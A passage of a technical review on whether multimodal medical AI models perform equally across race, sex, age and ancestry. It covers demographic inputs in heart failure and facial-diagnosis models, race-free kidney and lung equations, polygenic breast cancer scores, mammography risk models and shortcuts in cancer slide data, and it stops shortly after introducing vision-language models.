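*Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs* (June 2026) comes closest to testing demographic inputs directly, because the researchers ran their fused model with and without race. The model separates two types of heart failure. In heart failure with reduced ejection fraction (HFrEF), the heart's main chamber pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat, while in heart failure with preserved ejection fraction (HFpEF), that share is normal. The treatments differ, and doctors normally tell the types apart with an ultrasound scan, which many rural and poorer hospitals struggle to provide.

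The data were 3,853 X-rays from one Boston hospital, all showing fluid in the lungs. An image network produced one probability from the X-ray, and a random forest (a large set of decision trees) produced another from the patient's age, sex, race and comorbidities (other illnesses, such as diabetes). The fused model averaged the two probabilities (late fusion). The table shows the AUROC on the 347 test patients.

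| Group | Images alone | Images, demographics and comorbidities | The same without race |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.654 | 0.758 | 0.694 |
| Black | 0.777 | 0.712 | 0.740 |
| White | 0.647 | 0.736 | 0.682 |
| Women | 0.628 | 0.730 | 0.665 |
| Men | 0.600 | 0.724 | 0.617 |
| Up to 65 | 0.737 | 0.849 | 0.782 |
| 65–80 | 0.574 | 0.656 | 0.579 |
| Over 80 | 0.654 | 0.769 | 0.733 |

Fusion cut the difference in AUROC between Black and White patients from 0.130 to 0.024, partly by making predictions worse for Black patients. The image model had worked better for Black patients, but fusion lowered their AUROC by 0.065 and raised that of White patients by 0.089, leaving White patients with the higher AUROC. The drop for Black patients made up about two-fifths of the combined change. The difference in AUROC between the best-served and worst-served age groups grew from 0.163 to 0.193, although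 every age group gained.

The racial figures are also very uncertain. Only 50 of the test patients were Black, and the 95% interval for their AUROC under fusion runs from 0.557 to 0.843. If the test set had the same mix of heart failure types as the whole dataset, about 17 of those 50 had the reduced type. Moving one of the 17 from the right end of the ranking to the wrong end would lower the AUROC by 0.059, almost as much as the observed fall. The levelling down and the narrowing may therefore both be due to chance.

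The results by sex are more certain and less favourable. Women and men had almost the same AUROC under fusion, 0.730 and 0.724. But with the same threshold for both, sensitivity was 0.938 for women and 0.672 for men, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. The paper doesn't state which type counts as positive, but the numbers fit preserved ejection fraction, which 70% of the women and 47% of the men had. The model seems to favour the type that is more common in the patient's sex, which makes it more accurate for women with that type but less accurate for other women. Specificity was only 0.405 for women, compared with 0.670 for men, though the estimate for women is extremely imprecise.

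Leaving sex out of the inputs would probably not have prevented this. The image network had no demographic inputs, yet its sensitivity was 0.867 for women and 0.627 for men. A network that can recognise sex from an X-ray can learn by itself that women more often have the preserved type.

Removing race from the random forest lowered the overall AUROC from 0.758 to 0.694 and widened the racial gap to 0.058. The researchers took this as a sign that race stands in for social and clinical factors that the other inputs don't capture. For Black patients, though, the AUROC was higher without race (0.740) than with it (0.712), so including race narrowed the gap but made the model worse at ranking these patients.

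The size of the overall drop is suspicious too. All White patients have the same value for race, so the variable can help rank one White patient above another only by changing how the trees use the other inputs. Yet when race was removed, the AUROC fell by 0.054 among White patients and by 0.107 among men. Race was also only weakly related to the diagnosis, since 66% of Black and 58% of White patients had the preserved type. Chance differences between the two fitted forests seem at least as likely an explanation as anything about race. Settling the matter would require many refitted forests, a second hospital and diagnoses from ultrasound instead of billing codes. The study also has no version with comorbidities but no demographics, so the contribution of age and sex can't be separated out.

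### Rare genetic diseases: demographic inputs or more varied training data?

Many rare genetic diseases change the shape of the face, and the typical appearance varies with age and ancestry. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *GestaltMML*, therefore built a model that receives a photograph of the face and a line of text giving the patient's sex, age and ethnicity, followed by clinical features such as "intellectual disability". Image and text pass through the same network from the start (early fusion). The model ranks 528 diseases, and Wu and colleagues measured how often the correct one ranked first or in the top ten.

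They report that demographic details helped all groups somewhat and patients from minority groups most, but their detailed results are more mixed. The table shows how often the correct disease was in the top ten, with photographs alone and with demographic details added.

| Ancestry | Average number of test patients | Photograph alone | With demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| European | 452 | 4% | 20% |
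| Middle Eastern or West Asian | 34 | 3% | 26% |
| East Asian | 25 | 29% | 11% |
| Latin American or Hispanic | 20 | 5% | 43% |
| South Asian | 20 | 0% | 16% |
| Native American | 10 | 0% | 73% |
| Four African groups | 35 in total | 0% | 0% |

Results improved far more for Latin American and Native American patients than for Europeans. They got worse for East Asian patients and did not improve for any of the four African groups, which include African Americans. There were only ten Native American patients and two African Americans, so a single case can change these percentages a lot. The model was also given age and sex along with ethnicity, so the gains may have little to do with ethnicity.

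The photograph-only figures also make a poor baseline, because they come from a model that was trained on photographs and text together but tested without the text. A version that Wu and colleagues trained on photographs alone put the right disease in the top ten for 45% of patients with the more common syndromes. No test by ancestry gave the model clinical features without demographics, so the experiment doesn't show whether ethnicity adds anything once the model has the clinical features. This matters because a doctor would supply both in practice.

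The choice of training patients, as distinct from the choice of inputs, had a much larger effect. Wu and colleagues compared a model trained only on Europeans with one trained on all ancestries, using about 5,400 images and full text for each. With all ancestries included, the share of patients whose disease was ranked first rose from 22% to 72% for East Asians and from 24% to 65% for Middle Eastern and West Asian patients. For Europeans it fell from 72% to 53%, because matching the size of the two training sets meant dropping more than two-thirds of the European images. A developer who added patients of other ancestries without removing Europeans would not have to accept that loss.

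Demographic inputs can also mislead a model when a patient is unlike those in the training set. A model has little basis for using an age that is rare in its training data, and almost two-thirds of the patients in the database were under five. In tests on patients with two other syndromes, KBG and a disorder of the NAA10 gene, Wu and colleagues found that stating an older age made predictions unstable.

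### The case for race as an input, and against it

The best argument for including race is calibration. In the worked example from the first section, group B's scores ran half a point too low, so the same score meant a higher risk in group B than in group A. With half of each group ill, the exact conversions are

log-odds of illness = 2 × score − 2 in group A

log-odds of illness = 2 × score − 1 in group B

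where the log-odds is the logarithm of the probability of illness divided by the probability of health. A model without the group label must use one formula for everyone, but a model with the label can add 1 to the log-odds for patients in group B and be right on average in both groups. A threshold of 50% risk then gives both groups the same sensitivity, and nobody in group A is worse off.

*When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) cites several reviews in which models of cardiovascular risk often predicted better when given sex and race. Race may help, for instance, because high blood pressure is more common among African Americans.

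The main objection is that race is a poor proxy for whatever causes the difference between groups. If group B's scores are low because half its members have incomplete medical records, adding the same amount to every member's score overstates the risk for those with full records and understates it for the rest. A measure of how complete each record is would work better. Similarly, if the cause is inherited, measured genetic ancestry may work better than the race recorded on a form.

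A second objection is that when diagnostic labels already reflect missed disease, a model that knows each patient's group can directly learn the falsely low rate of disease in an underdiagnosed group. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, add that including race can act as a "smoke screen", making a difference in health look like a fixed fact about a group and drawing attention away from causes that could be fixed. US anti-discrimination rules are also relevant to the decision to include group information.

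Leaving race out does not fix biased labels, however. Cornelis and colleagues describe an American algorithm that used patients' past health care costs to measure need. Because less had been spent on Black patients who were just as ill, the cost data led the algorithm to underestimate their illness, which cut their access to extra care by more than half.

### What happened when medicine removed race from its equations

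Doctors have already had this argument over much simpler formulas, such as one that estimates kidney function from creatinine. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* describes the equation in use from 2009, which multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black.

A higher number means healthier kidneys, so the multiplier could delay treatment. In the United States, patients start building up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to about 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. A Black patient whose estimate would be 18 without the multiplier had an official result of 20.9 and couldn't start building up waiting time until the disease got worse.

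Two American kidney societies set up a task force in 2020 on the use of race in estimating kidney function. According to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, some people saw removing race as an unscientific concession to activists, while others thought a yes-or-no race term lacked scientific merit. The task force recommended a new equation without race, and the national transplant network made it compulsory for transplant decisions from 27 July 2022.

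The change has possible drawbacks, because lower estimates can lead doctors to give Black cancer patients smaller doses or exclude them from drug trials. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation with 340 Black trial patients and ten drugs, in which up to 18% would have received different advice depending on the equation. But for diabetes drugs, the effect in 300 Black patients was minimal. In an Amsterdam cohort of 21,617 people, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found slightly more kidney disease among participants of African descent and almost no change in how the equations classified people overall.

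Adjusting lung tests for race raised a different problem, because it could make a Black patient look healthier than a White patient with the same result. A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out, and the doctor compares the result with a reference value for someone of the same age, sex and height. Black people score 12–15% lower on average, as *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* notes, and the old equations treated the lower figure as normal for them. Suppose a Black patient and a White patient of the same age, sex and height each blow out 3 litres. If the reference value for the White patient is 4 litres, that patient is at 75% of normal. With a reference value 13% lower, the Black patient is at 86%.

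The evidence suggests that the lower figure is not harmless, which weakens the case for this adjustment. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* summarises studies in which low lung function carried a similar risk of death whatever the patient's race. Adjusting for race did not improve the prediction of clinical events and may have hidden emphysema in Black patients. In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single equation for everyone. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* points out that this equation is itself a weighted average of the old race-specific ones. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* reports that after one clinic serving many poorer patients made the switch, normal results became less common among Black patients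 and more common among White and Hispanic patients.

The lung case suggests judging an input to an AI model by whether it improves the prediction of something that matters to the patient, such as death or emphysema. An input that makes predictions match a group's average may only be building past harm into the definition of normal. Kidney estimates in records from before 2022 may already include the race multiplier, so a model trained on them can still receive information about race through a laboratory value even if the developer deletes the race column.

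### When naming a group harms it

Developers tend to assume that an extra input can only help. Suriyakumar and colleagues turned that assumption into two conditions, which any model with group labels should meet for every group:

error with the group's own label ≤ error of a model trained without labels

error with the group's own label ≤ error with any other group's label

Members of the group would do better to withhold their details if the first fails, and to lie about them if the second fails.

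Both can fail even when accuracy improves overall. In data on 1,152 people, adding age and sex to a model for sleep apnoea (interrupted breathing during sleep) cut the overall error rate on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%. But the error rate rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. Similar effects appeared in new patients.

The usual cause is a model that is too simple. Suppose young men and older women have a disease, while young women and older men don't. A standard model adds one amount to a patient's risk for being young and another for being female. Young women get both amounts, so the model gives them the highest risk, although none of them has the disease. In an invented example with 101 people, this model makes 24 errors, all on young women, while a model that isn't told age or sex makes 50.

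Suriyakumar and colleagues found that the standard way of adding group labels significantly harmed at least one group in most of the six clinical datasets they studied. They then examined race in a model that predicts death among 2,066 intensive care patients with kidney injury. The table shows how results on test patients changed, in percentage points, when they added sex and race. Calibration error is the average distance between predicted and observed risk, and a minus sign means improvement.

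| Group | Change in error rate | Change in calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | −3.5 | −2.1 |
| White women | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Women of other races | −6.6 | −1.8 |
| Black men | +2.7 | 0.0 |
| White men | −8.1 | +1.4 |
| Men of other races | +1.9 | 0.0 |

These results only partly support the calibration argument, because calibration improved for women but not for men. Black men had more errors with the labels than without them, and men of other races would have had an error rate 5.6 points lower if they had claimed a different race. The gain for Black women means little, because the model was still wrong about 55.5% of them, which is worse than a coin toss. A separate model trained only on Black women did 33 points better, though the group was very small.

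Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest giving each group whichever model serves it best: the one without labels, the one with labels or one trained on that group alone. They would include race only where evidence shows it helps, but would still collect it because nobody can measure a racial gap without it. The same approach is a sensible default for age and sex, because the sleep apnoea example shows that those labels can also do harm, even though their link to disease is much less disputed.

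Evidence on this question is hard to find. Cornelis and colleagues added age and race to a model that predicts whether an intensive care patient will stay more than three days. The error rate fell by about half a point for White patients but rose by 0.3 points for older non-White patients and by 2.2 points for non-White patients aged 18–45. When they used the same inputs to predict the length of stay in days, predictions improved for all four age and race groups, most of all for younger non-White patients.

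The yes-or-no result is too uncertain to act on, even with 13,337 test patients. Cornelis and colleagues derived the smallest group size at which any statistical test could reliably confirm a benefit for every group:

m = ln(1 + 4d(1 − 2v)²) / ln(1 + ε²)

Here d is the number of groups, v is the acceptable chance of a wrong conclusion and ε is the smallest improvement in the error rate that matters. With four groups and a 25% chance of a wrong conclusion, confirming an improvement of 2 percentage points takes at least 4,000 patients per group, and confirming one of 0.2 points takes about 400,000. Their smallest group had 696 patients. The heart failure test set had 50 Black patients. With two groups of that size, the labels would have to cut the error rate by about 15 points before any test could confirm the improvement.

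## Do genomic inputs help all ancestries equally?

Medical AI uses two kinds of genomic data. Inherited variants are DNA differences present from birth in nearly all of a person's cells, and they help predict who will develop a disease. Tumour mutations arise during life in the cells of a cancer and help predict how that cancer will behave. Either kind can work less well for some groups than for others, but for different reasons. The evidence is much better for inherited variants, especially in breast cancer, where researchers have tested the same genetic score in people of several ancestries and combined it with mammograms.

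### Building a polygenic risk score

A few rare inherited variants, such as harmful changes in the gene *BRCA1*, greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. But more than 75% of patients have no such variant (Shang, Ding and colleagues, 2024, *Generalizability of PGS313 for breast cancer risk in a Los Angeles biobank*). Many common variants also affect the risk, each by a small amount, and a polygenic risk score adds up their effects.

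To find these variants, researchers run a genome-wide association study. They read the DNA of thousands of people with the disease and thousands without it, and compare how often each common variant appears in the two groups. This gives each variant a weight β, the logarithm of the factor by which one copy multiplies the odds of disease. The researchers then decide which variants to keep. One of the most thoroughly tested breast cancer scores keeps 313, and a woman's score is

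score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₃₁₃x₃₁₃

where each x is the number of copies she carries (0, 1 or 2). Suppose there were only three variants, with weights of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.08. A woman with 2, 0 and 1 copies would score 0.28, so her odds of disease would be e^0.28 = 1.32 times those of a woman with no copies.

Finally, the researchers rescale the scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in a reference population. The 313-variant score's developers found that each additional standard deviation multiplied the odds of breast cancer by 1.61 in their European data. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in women with and without cancer, the formula from the first section's two-group example gives an AUROC of Φ(ln 1.61/√2) = 0.63, which matches the developers' result.

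An AUROC of 0.63 is low, but a polygenic score with that AUROC can still identify women at unusually high risk of breast cancer. In *Performance of different polygenic risk scores for breast cancer risk prediction*, Tanha, Law and colleagues (2026) estimate that the top 5% of women on one newer score have about 2.5 times the average risk. That is similar to the risk for women with a harmful variant in *ATM* or *CHEK2*, two genes that doctors already test.

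### Why a score loses accuracy in other populations

A variant helps to rank women only if some carry it and others don't. A variant with frequency q and effect β per copy contributes 2q(1 − q)β² to the variance of the scores. If its frequency is 40% in Europeans and 5% in another population, it contributes 0.48β² in Europeans and 0.095β² in the other population, about a fifth as much. Variants that are common only in the other population may be missing from the score, because a European study would include too few carriers to detect them.

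The correlations between neighbouring variants also differ between populations. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so variants that lie close together tend to occur together, which geneticists call linkage disequilibrium. Many variants in a score are markers, which don't affect risk themselves but lie near a variant that does. If the correlation between a marker and the causal variant is 0.9 in Europeans, the marker captures 0.9² = 81% of the causal variant's contribution to differences in risk. If the correlation is only 0.3 in another population, the marker captures 9%, but the score still gives it the weight estimated in Europeans.

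Zirpoli, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Addition of polygenic risk score to a risk calculator* that this affects people of mainly African ancestry most, because they have more genetic variation and shorter stretches of correlated variants. They add that much less genetic data exists for Black women with breast cancer. The 313-variant score was developed with data from a Northern European collection on 33,673 women with cancer and 33,381 without. Until 2022, every attempt to derive or validate a breast cancer score for women of African ancestry had failed.

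Genetic differences between populations seem to be less of an obstacle. *Genetic and Cellular Architecture of Breast Cancer Risk in Multi-Ancestry Studies* estimates that about 8,300 variants affect breast cancer risk in African populations, 5,200 in European and 4,400 in East Asian populations. These estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference, and they are consistent with a largely shared genetic basis. If that is right, larger studies of non-European populations should produce better risk scores for them.

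### The 313-variant score in Los Angeles

Shang and colleagues tested the score on women in one Los Angeles health system and assigned ancestry from their DNA. All the women had the same type of medical record and the same genetic test, so differences between hospitals could not explain differences between groups. In the table, the odds ratio is the factor by which a one-standard-deviation increase in the score multiplies the odds of cancer. The last column is a rough estimate based on the odds ratios and the spread of scores in each group.

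| Ancestry | Women with cancer | Odds ratio | Published AUROC | Estimated AUROC of the score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European | 1,466 | 1.52 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Latina | 220 | 1.51 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| East Asian | 207 | 1.46 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| African | 124 | 1.31 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The published AUROCs overstate the score's accuracy because they come from a model that also included age and nine numbers summarising each woman's genetic ancestry. They probably also overstate the gap in the score's accuracy between European and African ancestry, which is 0.09 in the published results but about 0.05 for the score alone, by the estimates in the last column. An earlier study that Shang and colleagues cite found the same gap for the score alone, with AUROCs of 0.60 in 33,594 European women and 0.55 in 2,801 women of African ancestry.

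The score may have done nearly as well in Latina women as in European women because the Latina group had more European ancestry than the East Asian and African groups. The results are uncertain for the smaller groups, and the odds ratios do not differ reliably between any two of the four groups. The researchers lacked usable data for 75 of the 313 variants, which may have weakened the score in all groups.

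The average score also differed between groups. It was about 0.4 European standard deviations higher in East Asian women than in European women, although breast cancer was slightly less common among East Asian women (10%, compared with 12%). If a clinic offered extra screening to every woman who scored above the cutoff for the top 10% of European women, about 16% of East Asian women and 8% of women of African ancestry would qualify, assuming scores are normally distributed. These differences would not reflect how common the disease is in each group.

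Developers can correct for this by comparing each woman with others of similar ancestry. *Adapting the BOADICEA breast and ovarian cancer risk models* describes a version of an established risk tool for the UK's ethnic groups, with separate variant frequencies, average scores and standard deviations for different ancestries. This correction removes a misleading difference in average scores, but it can't recover the information lost when the score's markers correlate poorly with the causal variants.

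### Better scores for women of African ancestry

Using more of the genome can improve a score. Tanha and colleagues compared the 313-variant score with genome-wide scores, most of which use about 1.1 million variants and shrink the weights of those with weak evidence. The AUROC was 0.58 with the 313-variant score and 0.66–0.69 with the genome-wide scores in British women of South Asian ancestry, and 0.57 and 0.59–0.65 respectively in women of African ancestry. But only 43 of the South Asian women and 27 of the women of African ancestry developed cancer, and the improvement for African ancestry was not statistically significant.

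A better remedy is to collect data from the population the score is meant for. Zirpoli and colleagues tested a score that other researchers had derived in 2022 from nearly 10,000 women of African ancestry with breast cancer and a similar number without. The score uses 56,920 variants and combines weights from African and European data. The test set contained 922 Black American women with breast cancer and 1,844 without, none of whom had contributed data to the score.

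The AUROC was 0.584 for the genetic score, 0.577 for a questionnaire-based clinical model and 0.623 for the two together. Combining them helped because they were almost uncorrelated (0.04). The researchers used a five-year risk threshold of 1.66% to define higher risk. Adding the genetic score raised the share of women above this threshold from 33% to 37% among those with cancer and lowered it from 30% to 28% among those without. Most of the women who developed cancer were still below the threshold.

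The newest scores use almost twice as much data. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Improved polygenic risk prediction models for breast cancer subtypes* (2026), used data from 17,391 women of African ancestry with breast cancer and 18,800 without, along with information from other ancestries. Their overall score had an AUROC of 0.612, both in the original data and in outside studies. This is close to the 313-variant score's 0.63 in Europeans, though the two figures come from different studies.

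Li and colleagues also built separate scores for subtypes of breast cancer. In the Los Angeles data, a higher score on the 313-variant test was linked to hormone-receptor-positive tumours, which respond to hormones, but only in European women. The other groups may have been too small to show a link. Black women more often have tumours without these receptors, including triple-negative cancer, an aggressive subtype. The new score for this subtype had an AUROC of 0.639, and 0.652 in outside data. A version with 162 variants reached 0.626. If these scores lead to earlier detection, they could help reduce a serious inequality. Breast cancer is about as common in Black American women as in White women, but Zirpoli and colleagues note that the death rate is 40% higher in Black women.

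However, "African ancestry" is a broad category. AZoLifeSciences' *Ancestry-Specific Genetic Models Advance Breast Cancer Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the research focused mainly on African American women and women of West African ancestry, and that populations in East, North and South Africa differ from them genetically. A woman whose parents came from Ethiopia may therefore benefit less from the new scores than one whose parents came from Nigeria.

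### The Kaiser study: mammogram, genes and clinical history

*Comparative 10-year performance of mammography artificial intelligence* (Arasu et al., 2026) tested a model that combines genetic data with images. The study followed 82,957 women in the Kaiser Permanente health system for up to ten years after a mammogram that showed no cancer, and 2,471 developed breast cancer in that time. It excluded women with known high-risk or moderate-risk gene variants, so the genetic part of the model used only common inherited variants.

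Each woman had three scores. The first came from Mirai, a neural network that estimated her future risk from her mammogram. *Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk* describes Mirai as designed to predict risk at several points in time and to give consistent results across mammography machines. The second was a clinical score based on information such as age, family history, breast density, and race or ethnicity. The third was the 313-variant score, adjusted for genetic ancestry.

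The main measure was the C-index, which extends AUROC to data on when a disease appears. It is the probability that the model gave the higher risk to whichever of two women developed cancer first, counting only pairs where that order is known.

| Scores used | C-index |
|---|---|
| Polygenic | 0.61 |
| Clinical | 0.62 |
| Mirai | 0.66 |
| Clinical and polygenic | 0.66 |
| All three | 0.70 |

Kaiser Permanente's *Breast cancer risk assessment improves with mammography AI and polygenic risk scores* reports the result for the clinical and polygenic scores combined. It also reports that, when researchers used the clinical score alone, the highest-risk group included 19% of the women who later developed cancer. When they used the clinical, polygenic and mammography AI scores together, it included 26%.

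Kaiser Permanente calls the study one of the largest and most diverse of its kind, but neither its release nor the study's abstract gives results by race or ethnicity. The cohort included 61,962 White, 7,256 Asian, 5,466 Latina and 3,414 Black women. Black women made up 4% of the cohort, so the overall C-index barely reflects the model's performance for them. If the model's C-index were 0.08 lower for Black women than for everyone else, the overall figure would fall by only about 0.003.

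Even a separate result for Black women would be imprecise. If they developed cancer at the same rate as the whole cohort, there would have been about 100 cases among them, enough to measure a C-index only to within roughly 0.06. That margin is larger than the gain from adding the polygenic score to the clinical one.

Even after adjustment for ancestry, a combined model can give the polygenic score the wrong weight. If it applied the European odds ratio from Los Angeles to everyone, a woman of African ancestry with a score two standard deviations above average would have her odds multiplied by 1.52² = 2.3. The correct factor, using the odds ratio for African ancestry, would be 1.31² = 1.7. If her score were two standard deviations below average, the model would multiply her odds by 0.43 instead of 0.58, so it might understate her need for screening. A developer could avoid this by estimating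 the weight separately for each ancestry, but that requires enough cancers in every group.

The three scores came from earlier work, but Arasu and colleagues fitted and tested the combination on the same cohort with cross-validation, so its C-index of 0.70 is an internal result. The benefit of adding genetic data was smaller at the Mayo Clinic. Scott, Kraft and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of a MIRAI 5-year risk model*, multiplied each woman's risk from Mirai by her relative risk from a polygenic score. Among 12,307 women, 250 of whom developed cancer within five years, this raised the C-index from 0.71 to 0.72.

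### Mammogram models across racial groups

Mammogram models don't depend on variant frequencies or correlations between markers, so there is less reason to expect them to fail in a particular ancestry. Three studies allow a comparison. *Mammography Study Suggests Deep Learning Model Offers More Accurate Risk Stratification* (Hall, 2026) describes a test of Mirai on 67,019 women at one American centre. *External Validation of a Mammography-Derived AI-Based Risk Model* tested a European model on an American screening population. *Validation of a Dynamic Risk Prediction Model Incorporating Prior Mammograms* (Jiang, Bennett and Colditz, 2025) tested a different score, based on breast tissue texture, on 206,929 women in British Columbia. These are the AUROCs by group.

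| Group | Mirai | European model | Texture score |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Black | 0.72 | 0.70 | too few women |
| Asian | 0.69 | not given | 0.77 (East), 0.75 (South) |
| Hispanic | 0.69 | not given | not given |
| Indigenous | not given | not given | 0.77 |

Comparing groups within a column is more reliable than comparing models across columns, because the studies differ in how far ahead they predicted and which cancers they counted. These differences can change the results a lot. *Current state of mammography-based artificial intelligence for future breast cancer risk prediction* (2026), a review of 41 studies, found a median AUROC of 0.75 when studies counted cancers diagnosed on the mammogram itself and 0.68 when they left these out. In both studies with results for Black women, the AUROC was slightly higher for them than for White women.

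The British Columbia results are less even. Jiang, Bennett and Colditz call the model's performance consistent and report no significant differences between White women and the other groups. But their confidence intervals suggest the gaps for East Asian and South Asian women are close to the usual threshold for significance, so it is too early to dismiss them. The province's clinics had recorded race or ethnicity for only 57% of the women.

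A follow-up study by an overlapping team is more encouraging. In *Generalizability of an AI-based mammogram risk score (MRS) for breast cancer*, Jiang, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested a texture score in more than 226,000 women from two North American cohorts. According to epocrates' *AI mammogram risk scores outperform existing breast cancer tools* (2026), the score was about as strongly linked to cancer in Black, East Asian, South Asian and Indigenous women as in White women, and it was well calibrated in every group evaluated. Scores were also distributed similarly across groups, so a single cut-off would select a similar share of each, which was not true of the 313-variant score in Los Angeles. However, the summary gives no figures by group, so we can't tell from it how close the results were.

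The training data may be part of the reason. *Investigating the relationship between breast cancer risk factors and an AI-generated mammographic texture feature* reports that the texture score's developers trained it on 10,126 racially diverse women. In earlier work on the model that uses previous mammograms, 27% of the women at one centre and 42% at another were Black, according to Applied Radiology's *AI Analysis of Multiple Mammograms Improves Breast Cancer Risk Prediction*. The developers of the 313-variant score did not have comparably diverse data.

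A model can have similar AUROCs in two groups but differ in how many future cancers it flags in each. The ASCO Post reports that in a test at Emory University in Atlanta, Mirai flagged 33.9% of the Black women who went on to develop cancer (its sensitivity), compared with 40.0% of the White women. Specificity was also slightly lower for Black women (90.7%, compared with 91.9%), so lowering the threshold for them to find more cancers would also give them more false alarms. The investigators described the two groups' results as similar.

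This question already matters in practice. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes a clinic that used Mirai to select women for a faster mammogram service, with a threshold meant to flag the top 10%. By contrast, the Frederick National Laboratory for Cancer Research (2026) notes that doctors do not yet use polygenic scores widely.

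### What a polygenic score would add in each ancestry

A rough calculation can show what happens to the gap when a developer adds a polygenic score to a mammogram model that works equally well in everyone. Suppose the mammogram model has an AUROC of 0.70 in both European and African ancestry. Assume also that the two scores are independent and normally distributed, and that the developer uses the correct weight for each group. If d is the distance between the average scores of women with and without cancer, in standard deviations, then

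d_combined = √(d_mammogram² + d_polygenic²) and AUROC = Φ(d_combined/√2)

| Polygenic score added | European ancestry | African ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 313 variants (Los Angeles estimates) | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Score built for African ancestry (Li and colleagues) | – | 0.72 |

With the 313-variant score, European women gain about three times as much as women of African ancestry, which opens a gap of about 0.02 where none existed. This is the opposite of levelling down, because both groups gain and nobody is worse off. Using the newer score for women of African ancestry almost closes the gap.

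The real gains may be smaller, as they were at the Mayo Clinic, and a badly chosen weight could make predictions worse for the group with less data. The calculation also assumes that every woman has a genetic test, which is less likely for women with poor access to specialist care. But it suggests that a score that works in each ancestry, confirmed by separate tests, is better than leaving genetic data out or accepting a wider gap.

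### Tumour genomics and The Cancer Genome Atlas

Models for people who already have cancer often combine images of tissue slides with molecular measurements of the tumour, such as which genes have mutated and how active each gene is. These models don't add up inherited markers, so the problems with linkage disequilibrium don't apply to them directly. The models depend much more on which patients and hospitals supplied the tumours.

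Most of what researchers know about such models comes from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of slides, scans and genomic data from American and other hospitals. Jennings, Broad and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning-based multimodal prognostic models integrating pathology images and high-throughput omic data*, reviewed 48 studies that predicted cancer survival from slides and molecular data, and all 48 used this collection. With one exception, the fused model beat simpler models that used one data type wherever the studies compared them.

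*Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists the atlas's 10,953 patients as 67.5% White, 7.9% Black and 5.9% Asian, with less than 1% in other named groups. About 18% have no group given, and excluding them raises the White share to 82%. Either way, a model trained on the atlas has few Black patients to learn from, though these figures don't show whether it works for them.

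Differences between hospitals are also a problem. Laboratories stain tissue with dyes to make cells visible, and each does it slightly differently. Chen and colleagues (2021) describe research showing that stain intensity in the atlas's slides can predict a patient's ethnicity, because hospitals use different staining methods and serve different populations. A network that recognises the hospital has therefore also learned something about the patient's likely ancestry.

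Suppose one hospital contributed many of the Black patients, stained its slides darker than other hospitals did and received patients at a later stage of disease. A network could learn that dark slides mean shorter survival. If the researchers split patients at random, this hospital's slides would be in both the training and test sets, and the shortcut would make the network look accurate. At a new hospital with dark stains and healthier patients, the predictions would be too pessimistic. Putting all of a hospital's patients in either the training set or the test set would help expose the problem.

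Differences in staining are probably not the only reason networks can predict race from slides. In the Mount Sinai survey described in the previous section, networks predicted race better than chance even though all the slides were stained in one place. Removing stain differences is worthwhile, but it wouldn't guarantee that a model doesn't use ancestry.

Developers also cannot assume that tumour genomics will correct a shortcut in the slides. Jennings and colleagues point out that the hospitals in the atlas also followed different sequencing procedures, and that these differences leave patterns in the molecular data. A fused model could then recognise the hospital from either data type. Only one of the 48 studies described steps to reduce such differences in both data types. Another dropped a hospital's patients because their slides still looked different after processing, which could itself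 bias the sample.

These studies provide little evidence about whether fused models work equally well across races. Eighteen of the 48 did not describe their patients at all, and only one described them well enough for the reviewers to judge whether they were representative. Only four studies assessed calibration, and few tested their models on outside data.

More analysis of the atlas alone would not solve this. It contains about 865 Black patients, and the models in the review cover cancers of 19 organs, so there are at most about 45 Black patients per organ on average. If a third of those 45 died during follow-up, the 95% interval for a C-index of 0.70 would be roughly 0.53 to 0.87. The reviewed models have C-indices from 0.55 to 0.86, so a test on 45 patients could hardly distinguish the best model from the worst.

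## Do models that read images and text together treat groups alike?

The classifiers described so far learned mainly from labelled cases, and each performs only the task its developers chose. Vision–language models learn from images paired with text, such as X-rays and their radiology reports. They can classify an image from a written description or answer questions about it in ordinary sentences. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can do this too, so patients and doctors can use such a model without dedicated medical software.

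### How the models learn and where bias can enter

One common design, based on a model called CLIP, has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce lists of numbers of the same length. Each training step might use 100 X-rays and their reports. Training adjusts both encoders so that the numbers for each X-ray move closer to those for its own report and further from those for the other 99. Nobody has to label the diseases, because the reports already describe them.

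To look for pneumonia, the user gives the model two sentences, "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and the model calculates which is closer to the X-ray. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model has seen no examples labelled for the task. BiomedCLIP, one of the frozen encoders in the INSPECT audits, also learned by matching images to text, but the auditors trained a separate classifier on its output.

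Another design connects an image encoder to a large language model, which answers in free text. The user's prompt can include the patient's history and a few solved cases as examples.

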